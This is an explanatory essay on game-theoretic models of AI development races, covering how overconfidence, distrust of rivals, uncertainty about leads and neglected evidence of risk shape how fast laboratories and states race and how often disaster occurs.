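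Suppose a developer and its rival compete for a prize worth V, making efforts a and b, and each unit of effort costs one unit of money. The developer's true chance of winning is a/(a + b). If it believes its effort is k times as productive as it really is, it thinks its chance is ka/(ka + b). It adds effort until another unit would raise its expected prize by only one unit of money, which happens when kbV/(ka + b)² = 1. If both developers have the same bias, each makes an effort of kV/(1 + k)².

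With a prize of 100 and no bias, each developer therefore puts in 25 units of effort. If each thinks it is twice as productive as it really is, each puts in only 22.2. When both put in 25, an accurate developer expects one more unit of effort to add 1 to its expected winnings. An overconfident developer expects it to add only 0.89, because it already puts its chance of winning at two thirds.

With more than two developers, mild overconfidence raises effort instead of lowering it. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris solved the contest for n players and found that each exerts an effort of k(n − 1)V/(k + n − 1)². The table shows each developer's effort when the prize V is 100.

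| Number of developers | Accurate (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 25 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 16 |
| Three | 22.2 | 25 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Five | 16 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 25 |

Effort rises with overconfidence as long as k is below n − 1, that is, as long as each developer still puts its chance of winning below one half. Believing it is more productive makes a developer try harder if it thinks it is behind the field, and relax if it thinks it is comfortably ahead. The bias needed to make developers spend as much in total as the prize is worth is not extreme. With five developers, a k of about 1.53 is enough, and each then puts its chance of winning at a little over 27% when it is really 20%.

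Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also show in the same paper that overconfidence always increases the number of entrants, even where it makes the contest more expensive by raising effort. Suppose the prize is 100 and each firm could earn 4 by doing something else. Five firms would enter if they judged their productivity accurately, but nine would enter if each thought itself twice as productive as it was. The nine would spend 144 in total, and each would lose about 5 on average. Since Gan found that the probability of catastrophe rises with the number of laboratories, overconfidence could make the race more dangerous by drawing in more laboratories, even if it made each one put in slightly less effort.

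Firms that judge their own ability accurately may also leave the race. By Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's formula, five competitors who each believe they are twice as productive as they really are are enough to keep an equally able but accurate firm out of the simplest version of the contest, because they spend so much that the accurate firm can't expect to make a profit. The remaining developers would then all be overconfident, although none of them had become more biased. If their overconfidence is very high, the accurate firm can enter again, because the others spend less.

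A laggard that wrongly believes it is as able as the leaders tries harder than it would if it knew the truth, but Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that it still makes less effort than the leaders and is less likely to win.

Other forms of overconfidence raise effort even when only two developers compete. In an earlier draft, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris describe a 2004 study by Ando, who found that a competitor that overrates the prize always tries harder. In the simple contest above, if both developers believe the prize is 200 when it is 100, each spends 50 instead of 25.

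Underrating one's costs works in a similar way. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, showed that moderate overconfidence of this kind can help a competitor against an unbiased opponent. Suppose one developer thinks that effort costs half as much as it does. In the simple contest, it spends 44.4, and its discouraged rival cuts back to 22.2. The biased developer wins two thirds of the time and earns 22.2 on average, twice as much as its rival. But it would have earned 25 if it had judged its costs accurately, so here it gains only relative to its rival. Ludwig and colleagues found that in some contests it can also gain in absolute terms.

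The effect of overconfidence also depends on the form of the contest. In a tournament, the developer with the best result wins, and each result depends on ability, effort and luck. Santos-Pinto found in 2010 that when two equal players in a tournament become more overconfident, both try harder. Mild overconfidence makes each unit of effort seem to add more to the result, while the race still looks close enough for that to matter. In *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (2024), he and Sekeris let the two players differ in confidence and found that a moderately overconfident player tries harder than an accurate rival of equal ability, but a very overconfident one does not. In another 2024 draft, they noted that the more overconfident player in a two-player Tullock contest always makes the smaller effort.

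It isn't obvious which of these contests is closer to AI development. A tournament seems to fit better if the developer with a clear technical lead nearly always wins, and a Tullock contest if a developer that is far behind still has a fair chance.

The saviour premium affects a contest in the same way as overrating the prize. Suppose V is 50, I is 20 and D is 100. For an accurate developer, winning is worth 0.7 × 50 − 20, or 15, more than losing. For one that rates its own safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, winning is worth 0.8 × 50 − 20 + 10, or 30, more than losing. If both developers think this way, each doubles its effort in a two-player Tullock contest. Complacency from overrating their own productivity could cancel the increase, but each would have to think itself almost six times as productive as it was.

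Complacency about a lead may still directly benefit safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are visible, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by its enmity. Two equal teams with an enmity of 1 would take no precautions. If each wrongly believed that it was 0.2 ahead and that its rival knew this, each would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster would fall from 100% to 80%. A laboratory that overrates its lead thinks it has time for more testing. Overrating its safety has the opposite effect, because the laboratory then thinks it needs less testing.

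### Can overconfidence pay?

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) argues that competition can favor overconfidence rather than weed it out. In its model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. An individual that makes no claim gains and loses nothing.

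Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its opponent, but it sees its opponent's strength with some error. Overconfident individuals also overestimate their own strength by a fixed amount. Johnson and Fowler then let the more successful types spread, through reproduction or imitation, and looked at which level of confidence took over.

When errors about opponents followed a normal distribution, overconfidence took over if r was more than about 0.7 times c, and underconfidence took over if r was lower. Accurate self-assessment survived only exactly at the threshold. In a simpler version, where every error had the same size, overconfidence took over completely only if r was more than 1.5 times c. When r was between one third of c and 1.5 times c, overconfident and underconfident individuals could coexist, and accurate ones could also survive if the errors were small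 enough.

Overconfidence helps an individual in this model because a stronger opponent sometimes doesn't claim the resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100 units, a fight does 50 units of harm, and one individual is certain to lose any fight. It should still claim the resource if the chance that its opponent stays out is more than one in three. An overconfident individual gets these unclaimed resources, and it doesn't avoid fights that it would have won. The benefit doesn't come from bluffing, since opponents cannot see how confident it is. But a moderately overconfident individual does better than one that claims every resource regardless of the opponent.

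One weakness in applying this to laboratories is that the individuals only compare strengths and never weigh the prize against the cost of a fight. Johnson and Fowler point out that overconfidence makes them behave as if they had done that calculation. A laboratory that can estimate costs and benefits directly could make the same bold claims without deceiving itself. The argument fits better if laboratories follow their founders' instincts, or if investors back whoever sounds most certain.

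The other difficulty is that the cost of a fight falls only on those who take part. When that cost is large, it keeps overconfidence in check because cautious individuals avoid it. A catastrophe that harms everyone equally has no such effect, because it leaves the order of success unchanged and the same types keep spreading. Only the private costs of competing, such as I, still put overconfident individuals at a disadvantage.

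In the earlier example with a prize of 50, the developer that releases first expects to lose 15 and the other expects to lose 30. Anyone comparing the two would therefore imitate the first, although both would have done better never to release. Overconfidence still gives a developer an advantage over a more cautious rival, but it no longer helps in absolute terms. Soldà et al. (2021), in *Why Overconfidence Creates an Inefficient Equilibrium*, suggest that the same distinction could reconcile the drawbacks and benefits of overconfidence. They note that people sometimes accept a worse outcome to rank higher than others.

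Selection also works only if some developers survive. A catastrophe that destroyed every laboratory would leave none to learn from it, and until then every release on record would have gone well. Overconfident developers would therefore look successful, but their success would be weak evidence that they had judged the risk correctly. Smaller accidents could correct this, but only if they harmed the laboratory responsible more than its rivals.

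Johnson and Fowler thought that overconfidence might persist in settings where it no longer helped, and they expected it to be especially common with novel or complex technologies. In their model, the most successful level of overconfidence increases with the size of individuals' errors about their opponents. Without such errors, the weaker side would always give way, so there would be no fights and nothing to gain from overconfidence.

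## Models in which developers misjudge their rivals

A developer can judge its own system correctly and still be wrong about its rival. It might overestimate how close behind the rival is, or think the rival would keep going whatever anyone else did. The second mistake is the most harmful in the models below. Two developers who would both like to stop can race until disaster if each believes the other would never stop.

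### How far accurate firms go

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modeled two firms that advance the same technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits forever. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on how far the leader has advanced. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

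As an invented example, let u be a firm's monthly profit, t_i the number of months for which it has advanced, and t_j the number for its rival:

u = e^(0.02t_i) × e^(0.2t_i)/(e^(0.2t_i) + e^(0.2t_j)).

The first factor is the value of the market, which grows by 2% for each month the firm advances. The second is the firm's share of the market, which is one half when the firms are level. Let the hazard be 0.01t a month, where t is the leader's progress in months, so it is 1% a month after one month of progress and 12% a month after twelve.

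A firm gains from advancing a little further if the growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard rate. This condition doesn't depend on how heavily the firm discounts the future, because advancing raises all of its future profits by the growth rate and puts all of them at risk at the hazard rate.

If the two firms could make a binding agreement to stop at the same time, neither would gain market share by going on. Profits would grow at 2% a month, and the firms would stop after two months, with a 2% chance of disaster by then. Without such an agreement, a firm whose rival stopped at two months would do best to continue alone until about month 7.2, taking customers as it went, so neither firm wants to be the one that stops at two months.

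Fudenberg and Koh instead worked out how far the leader goes. It goes at least as far as a monopolist, by which they mean a firm whose rival never advanced. In the example, the monopolist's profit grows at a rate of 0.02 + 0.2/(e^(0.2t) + 1), and it stops at about month 6.4, when that rate falls to the hazard. A more advanced rival has more customers for the leader to win, so the last firm still advancing always has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

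The upper bound is the stopping point of an imaginary firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. When the firms are level, a firm whose rival stopped would start to gain market share at 10% a month, on top of the market's 2% growth. The imaginary firm therefore always expects growth of 12% a month, even though its rival keeps pace and their shares stay equal. It stops only when the hazard reaches 12%, in month 12.

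The model's two players are rational and predict each other correctly. The deluded firm that holds this belief is only a benchmark. The players never pass month 12 because if one stopped then, the other would gain nothing by continuing. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, since the other will see it and stop too.

A stop before month 12 does not have this effect. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times, with the leader stopping somewhere between the two bounds. In the example, the chance of a disaster before the leader stops is 18% if it stops at month 6.4 and 51% if it stops at month 12. Firms with accurate beliefs can therefore both stop at month 12, just as firms that kept underestimating each other's persistence would, so stopping then does not show that they misjudged each other.

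In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of a firm's decision when its rival is sure to release. Here, a greater danger slows the firms down, because one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. Doubling the hazard lowers the bounds to about 4.1 and 6 months.

This result also requires the danger to end when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if an advanced technology stays dangerous afterwards, only increases in the risk restrain the firms. A severe but constant risk would not stop them, and firms that already faced a higher constant risk would race for longer because they would have less to lose.

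### When news of a stop travels slowly

So far, each firm has known immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh next add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the danger that the rival creates.

Their numerical example is a situation in which both firms would like to stop immediately, as long as the other does too. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year. Disaster strikes at an average rate of once a year while anyone is advancing. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year. If both stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, each expects only 1.18 years' worth. (The example breaks one of the paper's own conditions, that the discount rate exceed the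 25% at which profits grow while both firms race, but the payoffs used here are finite without it.)

If news takes two years on average, a firm that stops first expects a payoff of 3.24, which is less than 10 but still better than racing forever. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, stopping first is better than racing forever as long as the average delay is below 15 years. With longer delays, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although there are still equilibria in which the firms stop.

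Even with faster news, each firm would rather have the other stop first, because it could keep gaining ground until it learned that the other had stopped. Both may therefore continue past the point at which they would have stopped with perfect information. When news arrives quickly, a firm gains little by holding out, and the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

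### Three levels of trust

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In the last part of the model, each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops, and neither knows the other's type. If the delay averages two years, a rational firm's payoffs, measured in years of current profit, are as follows.

| What the firm does | If its rival is rational | If its rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
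| Stops at the same time as a rational rival would | 10 | 0.74 |
| Races until it learns that a rational rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, while a rational rival waits for news | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races forever, and so does its rival | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If a firm stops and its rival never does, the firm does 0.44 worse than if it had raced. If a rational rival is stopping now, the firm does 4.55 better by joining it than by racing on until the news arrives. The firm should therefore join if it believes the chance that its rival is rational is above about 9%. If the rival is rational, stopping first is 2.07 better than racing forever, and the firm should do it if it believes that chance is above about 17%.

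Below 9%, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race forever, so disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may both stop immediately or both race forever, depending on what they expect of each other, because neither would stop first. Above 17%, stopping immediately is still an equilibrium, and races between rational firms rarely go on forever. If each firm thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4%.

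Speeding up news about whether a rival has stopped can worsen the outcome at first, even if speeding it up further improves it. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8.3%. If news takes two and a half years on average to arrive, rational firms can stop together, because a firm that waited for confirmation would spend too long in danger. If news takes one year, waiting for confirmation against a rational rival that has stopped is worth 6.88 instead of 5. Each firm then prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops, and they race forever.

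Stopping first becomes worthwhile once the average delay is below about seven months. At six months, a firm that stops before a rational rival expects a payoff of 6.27, because the rival soon finds out and stops too. For firms with this level of trust, the harmful range of delays runs from seven months to 2.3 years. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore end a pause that had relied on trust alone. However, the problem is fairly narrow, since in this example it arises only if firms put the chance that a rival is rational between about 7% and 12%.

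### When the distrust is mistaken

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms start with the correct probability that a rival is rational. If both firms are rational but each wrongly puts that probability at 5%, the same thresholds imply that they race until disaster strikes. Each expects a payoff of 1.18 when both could have had 10, although neither has misjudged the technology or wants the race to continue.

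Nothing that happens during the race corrects the mistake. A rational firm with this little trust behaves exactly like one that would never stop, so a firm can't learn which type it faces by watching its rival race. It would find out only if its rival stopped, and neither firm is willing to stop first.

One trusting firm might be enough to end the race. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be rational or to never stop, while B puts the chance that A is rational at 5%. A knows that B is too suspicious to stop first, so A has no reason to wait. A's expected payoff is about 1.99 from stopping first, compared with 1.18 from racing. B stops when it learns that A has stopped, because a rational firm in this example gains nothing by advancing past a stopped rival. B's mistaken distrust therefore delays the end of the race but does not prevent it.

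Trusting a rival too much also does much less harm here than trusting it too little. A firm that stops when its rival never will loses 0.44, while two rational firms that fail to stop lose 8.82 each. But the trust thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. If disasters occurred at a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, racing would be more attractive, and the minimum trust needed for rational firms to stop would rise from about 9% to 38%. Two rational firms that each gave the other a one-in-three chance of being rational would then race forever.

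Such distrust is a bias only if the evidence supports more trust, and a developer may have little evidence either way. An offer to slow down together, like the one the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic made in January 2026, is weak evidence because a developer with no intention of stopping could make it too. Firms in the model also stop forever, whereas a real laboratory can restart, which is a good reason for distrust. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their upper bound no longer holds if a firm can resume, and that threats to resume could either prolong a race or enforce an earlier stop.

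### Uncertainty about who is ahead

A developer can be uncertain about how advanced its rival is without being biased, and uncertainty and bias can affect a race differently.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but the state with the higher score no longer always wins. If two states have scores k_i and k_j, the first wins with probability e^(mk_i)/(e^(mk_i) + e^(mk_j)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 69% of the time if m is 4 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

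Suppose two states know each other's capability and each considers losing as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). Solving the model's equations gives these probabilities of disaster.

| | Equally capable | One ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small leads matter less (m = 4) | 50% | 15% |
| Small leads matter more (m = 20) | 90% | 14% |

Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states discover a large gap, the leader can be careful and still expect to win. If they discover that they are level, both take less care, and much more so when a small lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which capabilities are public with races in which each state knows only its own, and found the public races safer unless a small lead was very likely to decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues found information more harmful, partly because even the smallest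 lead settles the race in their model.

States in the private-information version know the range of capabilities their rival might have and how likely each one is, so they are uncertain but not biased. A biased state would err in a particular direction, and the direction matters a great deal. Suppose m is 4, the two states are equally capable, and each expects its rival to see the race as it does.

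| What each state believes | Safety level it chooses | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It is ahead by 1 | 1 | 0% |
| The two are level (correct) | 0.5 | 50% |
| It is behind by 1 | 0.32 | 68% |

A false belief that the race is close can also do harm. If one state really is ahead by 1 but both believe they are level, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. The probability of disaster is then 50% instead of 15%. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a similar pressure on the Manhattan Project, which put speed before safety partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

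In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose their safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states instead learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can either wait to understand the technology better or use a version it already knows how to build. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that is behind has an additional reason to wait, because it may catch up.

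Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be more or less dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises when it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is only somewhat behind, it gambles on an unsafe version. They compare the laggard in this case to a runner who can win only by taking a shortcut. The danger then falls when the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to gamble.

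A mistaken belief about who is ahead could therefore have opposite effects in different races. A state that wrongly thinks it is hopelessly behind might give up, which would make the race safer. A state that is level with a bitter rival but wrongly thinks it is slightly behind might take a gamble it would otherwise have avoided. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing earlier work by the same group, note that a state that overestimates its rival's capability may put too much into speed.

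### Whether the race is real

A more basic mistake would be to believe in a race that isn't happening. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the field's future, titled a 2023 essay "AI is not an arms race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubted that a race to AGI had begun, although they acknowledged that political rhetoric had moved in that direction. They define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others do. A company that develops AI quickly because customers will pay for it is not racing in this sense, so fast development alone does not show that anyone is racing.

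Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the race as its supporters see it. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing adds catastrophic risks for everyone, including the winner, and that being first might not bring lasting dominance.

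If they are right, the actual incentives differ from the perceived ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the added risk lowers every payoff by 2 whenever either country races. If both hold back, each still gets 3. If one races alone, it now gets 2 and its rival gets −2. If both race, each gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is better only if the probability that the other country races is above one third. The countries then face a coordination problem, as in the RAND model when the risk is large, rather than the prisoner's dilemma they seemed to face.

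However, correcting one country's view of the risk would not necessarily end the race. Suppose both governments understand the true payoffs, but each wrongly thinks the other still sees the original prisoner's dilemma. Each then expects the other to race, because racing is the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Given that expectation, each does better by racing too.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to get there first. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. They quote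 the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

This evidence counts against an all-out race between governments, but it is weaker than it might seem, because public statements cannot rule out a secret program and a country could race without the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. American politicians have talked as if a race were under way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration titled its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. American companies could also race one another even if China did not take part.

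The main reply to the claim that the race is imaginary is that believing in a race can create one. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely believed. In the example with the added risk, a country that puts the chance of its rival racing above one third will race, which gives its rival a good reason to do the same. Each country's prediction that the other would race then comes true, but each was wrong to think that the other would have raced anyway.

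Denying that there is a race helps only if the denial is correct and both sides believe it. A country that held back because it wrongly thought its rival was also holding back would get −2, the worst payoff in the example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and argue that a country can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation or deterrence.

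One explanation for the mistake comes from international relations. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Robert Jervis's 1976 work for the idea that states tend to be too pessimistic about the intent behind a rival's arms build-up. This would explain how two frightened countries could end up in the low-trust part of Fudenberg and Koh's model. A government that builds up arms out of fear knows its own motive, but its rival sees only the build-up, which would look the same if the motive were conquest. Stafford and colleagues describe the American chip restrictions of 2022 as an effort to keep the Chinese military from developing new weapons, but a suspicious observer in Beijing could see them as an attempt to win a race.

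Some of the pessimism may also come from lobbying. Rendall and colleagues note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers. They think some people who promote the race are sincere, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. A company that knowingly exaggerates is acting on incentive rather than bias, but officials who trust it may come to believe that the rival will never stop.

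## Models in which developers ignore evidence of risk

A developer can learn about danger from its own tests, from accidents, and from rivals that hold back or issue warnings. In the models below, developers have such evidence but do not always act on it, and they usually release earlier as a result. Some of this apparent neglect is reasonable, because a rival had reason to distort the evidence.

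### What a rival's restraint reveals

Suppose five laboratories have each built a similar system. Releasing it would be bad for the world, with a net value of −1, but nobody knows this. Each laboratory makes its own estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each wants only what is best for everyone, so it releases if its estimate is positive.

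A single laboratory overestimates by more than 1, and so releases, 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or 42%, so at least one releases 58% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The estimates are right on average, but whether a release happens depends on the most optimistic laboratory, whose estimate is on average 1.16 too high. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

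The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one laboratory can block an action. If a pause would be worth +1 but needs the consent of all five laboratories, each refuses 16% of the time, so the pause fails 58% of the time.

The curse can arise even when developers are unselfish and their estimates are unbiased, but only if their errors are at least partly independent. If all five laboratories relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same error, and the chance of a release would stay at 16%.

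A laboratory can correct for the curse by judging the release as if it already knew that the other four had decided against it. Its choice matters only in that case, which suggests that the others' estimates were negative. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate each laboratory should require before releasing when good and bad releases are equally common and most are worth between −1 and +1. With two laboratories, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. For four laboratories, this stricter threshold cuts the chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead from about 50% to 9%, but it leaves a 6% chance that all four pass up a release worth +1.

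Inferring risk from rivals' decisions not to release becomes circular when every laboratory does it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through a simpler case, adapted here to five laboratories. Before testing, a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good release would gain as much as a bad one would lose. Each laboratory's tests give the right answer 75% of the time. If every laboratory follows its own tests, four rivals that have not released must all have had bad results. A laboratory with a good result should then put the chance that release is good at only 1 in 28, and hold back too. But if all five held back whatever their tests showed, they would learn nothing from each other's decisions, and a laboratory with a good result would again have reason to release. In equilibrium, each laboratory with a good result releases about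 43% of the time in this example.

### Players who neglect what others know

Many people overlook some of what others' actions reveal about what those others know. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models players who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter χ measures this neglect, from 0, where players make full use of others' actions as evidence, to 1, where they learn nothing from them.

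In their introductory example, a used car is on sale for $1,000. The seller knows whether the car is good or worthless, while the buyer thinks each is equally likely. A good car is worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer, so only the owner of a worthless car would accept the price. A fully cursed buyer knows that half of all sellers will accept but fails to connect this with the car's quality. The buyer therefore values the car at $1,500 and agrees to the deal, but the sale only goes through if the car is worthless.

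For the five laboratories, a cursed belief is a weighted average. A laboratory with a good test result gives weight χ to the 75% supported by its own test and weight 1 − χ to the 1 in 28 it would get by also taking into account the silence of its four rivals. If χ is above 0.65, the average is above 50% and the laboratory follows its own test. The table gives the results for different degrees of neglect, and for a majority vote in which each laboratory reports its own result.

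| How the laboratories decide | Someone releases when release is bad | Nobody releases when release is good |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore silence (χ above 0.65) | 76% | 0.1% |
| They half ignore it (χ = 0.5) | 62% | 2% |
| They make full use of it (χ = 0) | 43% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

The middle rows matter most for real decisions. In the experiments that Eyster and Rabin analyzed, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the results better than full use of others' information, with one exception. But their evidence from small juries was weaker, and the LessWrong essay cites research showing that firms bid quite rationally in federal auctions. Firms that bid often can learn from overpaying, whereas a laboratory would have few chances to learn from catastrophic releases.

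A vote does much better than even perfect reasoning about silence, and it works for fully cursed laboratories because each only has to report what its own tests show. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend sharing the evidence. In the first example, if the five laboratories averaged their estimates, the chance of a release worth −1 would fall from 58% to about 1%. As a precedent for acting together, they cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. That discussion took place at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

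Deciding who votes is harder, because someone who concluded early on that a technology was too dangerous may never have acquired the means to build it. A vote among those who can build it would therefore favor optimists. Deferring to the majority can also prevent beneficial acts. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access to them would presumably have voted against it. But they suggest that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the ones that didn't.

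In a real race, it can be hard to tell why a rival hasn't released its system. If the system is unfinished, the delay reveals nothing about danger, so a developer is right to ignore it. The delay is much stronger evidence of danger when the rival clearly has a finished system and is giving up a large prize. This evidence also arrives month by month, whereas cursed equilibrium assumes that players choose a complete plan at the start. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the idea to games with several stages.

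### Why a laboratory may discount a rival's warning

Laboratories could avoid these guesses by sharing their findings, but a competitor's warning may look like an attempt to slow everyone else down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, studies two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

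One result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their position in the race. Even a compelling warning then doesn't lead them to act together. Hysteresis means that what happens now depends partly on what happened before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety project lowers a laboratory's payoff by 10 and removes a danger that would lower it by 100 if real. Falling behind the rival lowers the payoff by another 40, and getting ahead raises it by 10. If neither laboratory has started the project, one that acts alone loses 50, so it acts only if it thinks the danger is more than 50% likely to be real. If both are already doing the project, one that drops out gains 10 from skipping the project and 10 from getting ahead, so both continue as long as they think the danger is more than 20% likely to be real. Now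 suppose a warning raises their estimate from 5% to 40%. Two laboratories that had started earlier would continue, but two that had not started would do nothing, although each would expect to be 30 better off if both acted.

Neither laboratory is biased in this example, because both accept the 40%. The more a laboratory thinks it would lose by falling behind, the stronger a warning must be to justify slowing down alone. In September 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Taken literally, this view implies that no warning could justify slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quoted him, also noted that laboratories had warned of extreme danger for years while their business grew enormously. A laboratory that believed its own warnings would still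 behave this way if it feared falling behind, although outsiders may conclude that the warnings are insincere.

The other result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in all shared evidence if it exaggerates a danger by disclosing only its most alarming evidence. Suppose laboratory B initially thinks a danger is 20% likely, and laboratory A warns of it 90% of the time if it is real. If A also gives a false warning 10% of the time when the danger isn't real, B should believe the danger is 69% likely after a warning. If A gives false warnings half the time, B should believe it is only 31% likely. If B acts only on dangers it considers at least 50% likely, it would act on the warning in the first case and ignore it in the second, even if the danger were real.

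A could cause this problem without lying, by running ten honest tests and publishing only the worst result. The paper concludes that for a warning to be as credible as possible, the rival must be able to nearly verify the evidence for itself. In the example, if B could expose at least 55% of the false warnings from the unreliable version of A before acting, it would act on the rest, and A would have less reason to exaggerate.

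B's suspicion is a bias only if A's record does not support it. If A gives false warnings 10% of the time, and B has good evidence of this but still assumes the rate is 50%, B is ignoring evidence. B's reaction when its own testers find the same result could help show why it doubts A's warnings. B should act on the result if it doubts A's motives, but will probably find fault with its own testers too if it does not want to believe in the danger.

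Silence about test results raises the same problem as silence about release. In Eyster and Rabin's model of election candidates who can reveal or conceal their records, fully rational voters assume the worst of any candidate who conceals, so every candidate reveals. Cursed voters think that even good candidates might conceal their records, which lets candidates with fairly bad records hide them. A laboratory that withholds its safety results would likewise benefit if its rivals and customers didn't consider why it withheld them.

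### When more testing makes a developer surer and wronger

A developer can also fail to learn from evidence in its own tests. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models confirmation bias in a person who leans towards one of two conclusions. The person sometimes misreads evidence against that conclusion as evidence for it, without noticing, and then updates their beliefs correctly given the misreading.

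Suppose a developer starts out 60% sure that its unsafe system is safe. An unsafe system fails each test 60% of the time, and a safe one fails 40% of the time. As long as the developer thinks the system is more likely safe than not, it misreads one failed test in three as a pass, perhaps by blaming a faulty test. In a typical run of 20 tests, the system fails 12 and passes 8, but the developer counts 8 failures and 12 passes.

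The odds that the system is safe start at 1.5. Each pass multiplies them by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the developer leans towards "safe" throughout, its odds after 20 tests are 1.5 to the power of 5, so it is 88% sure that the system is safe when it should be 23% sure. After 100 typical tests, it is 99.98% sure when it should be less than 0.1% sure.

Further testing reliably corrects the mistake only if misreading is rare enough. In this example, a developer that misreads more than one failure in six will see the evidence as pointing towards safety. An early run of failures can still correct the mistake by removing the developer's initial optimism. But this developer has a 51% chance of becoming permanently convinced that its unsafe system is safe, whereas an unbiased developer would eventually discover the truth.

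The model therefore predicts that a biased developer may test for as long as a careful one and sincerely report the results, yet release a more dangerous system. An auditor who knew about the bias would interpret the same report differently. If the system were safe, the developer should have counted about 15 passes in 20 tests, because it would have misread some of a safe system's failures too. A count of 12 is typical of an unsafe system. Starting from the same 60%, the auditor would conclude that the system was only 39% likely to be safe.

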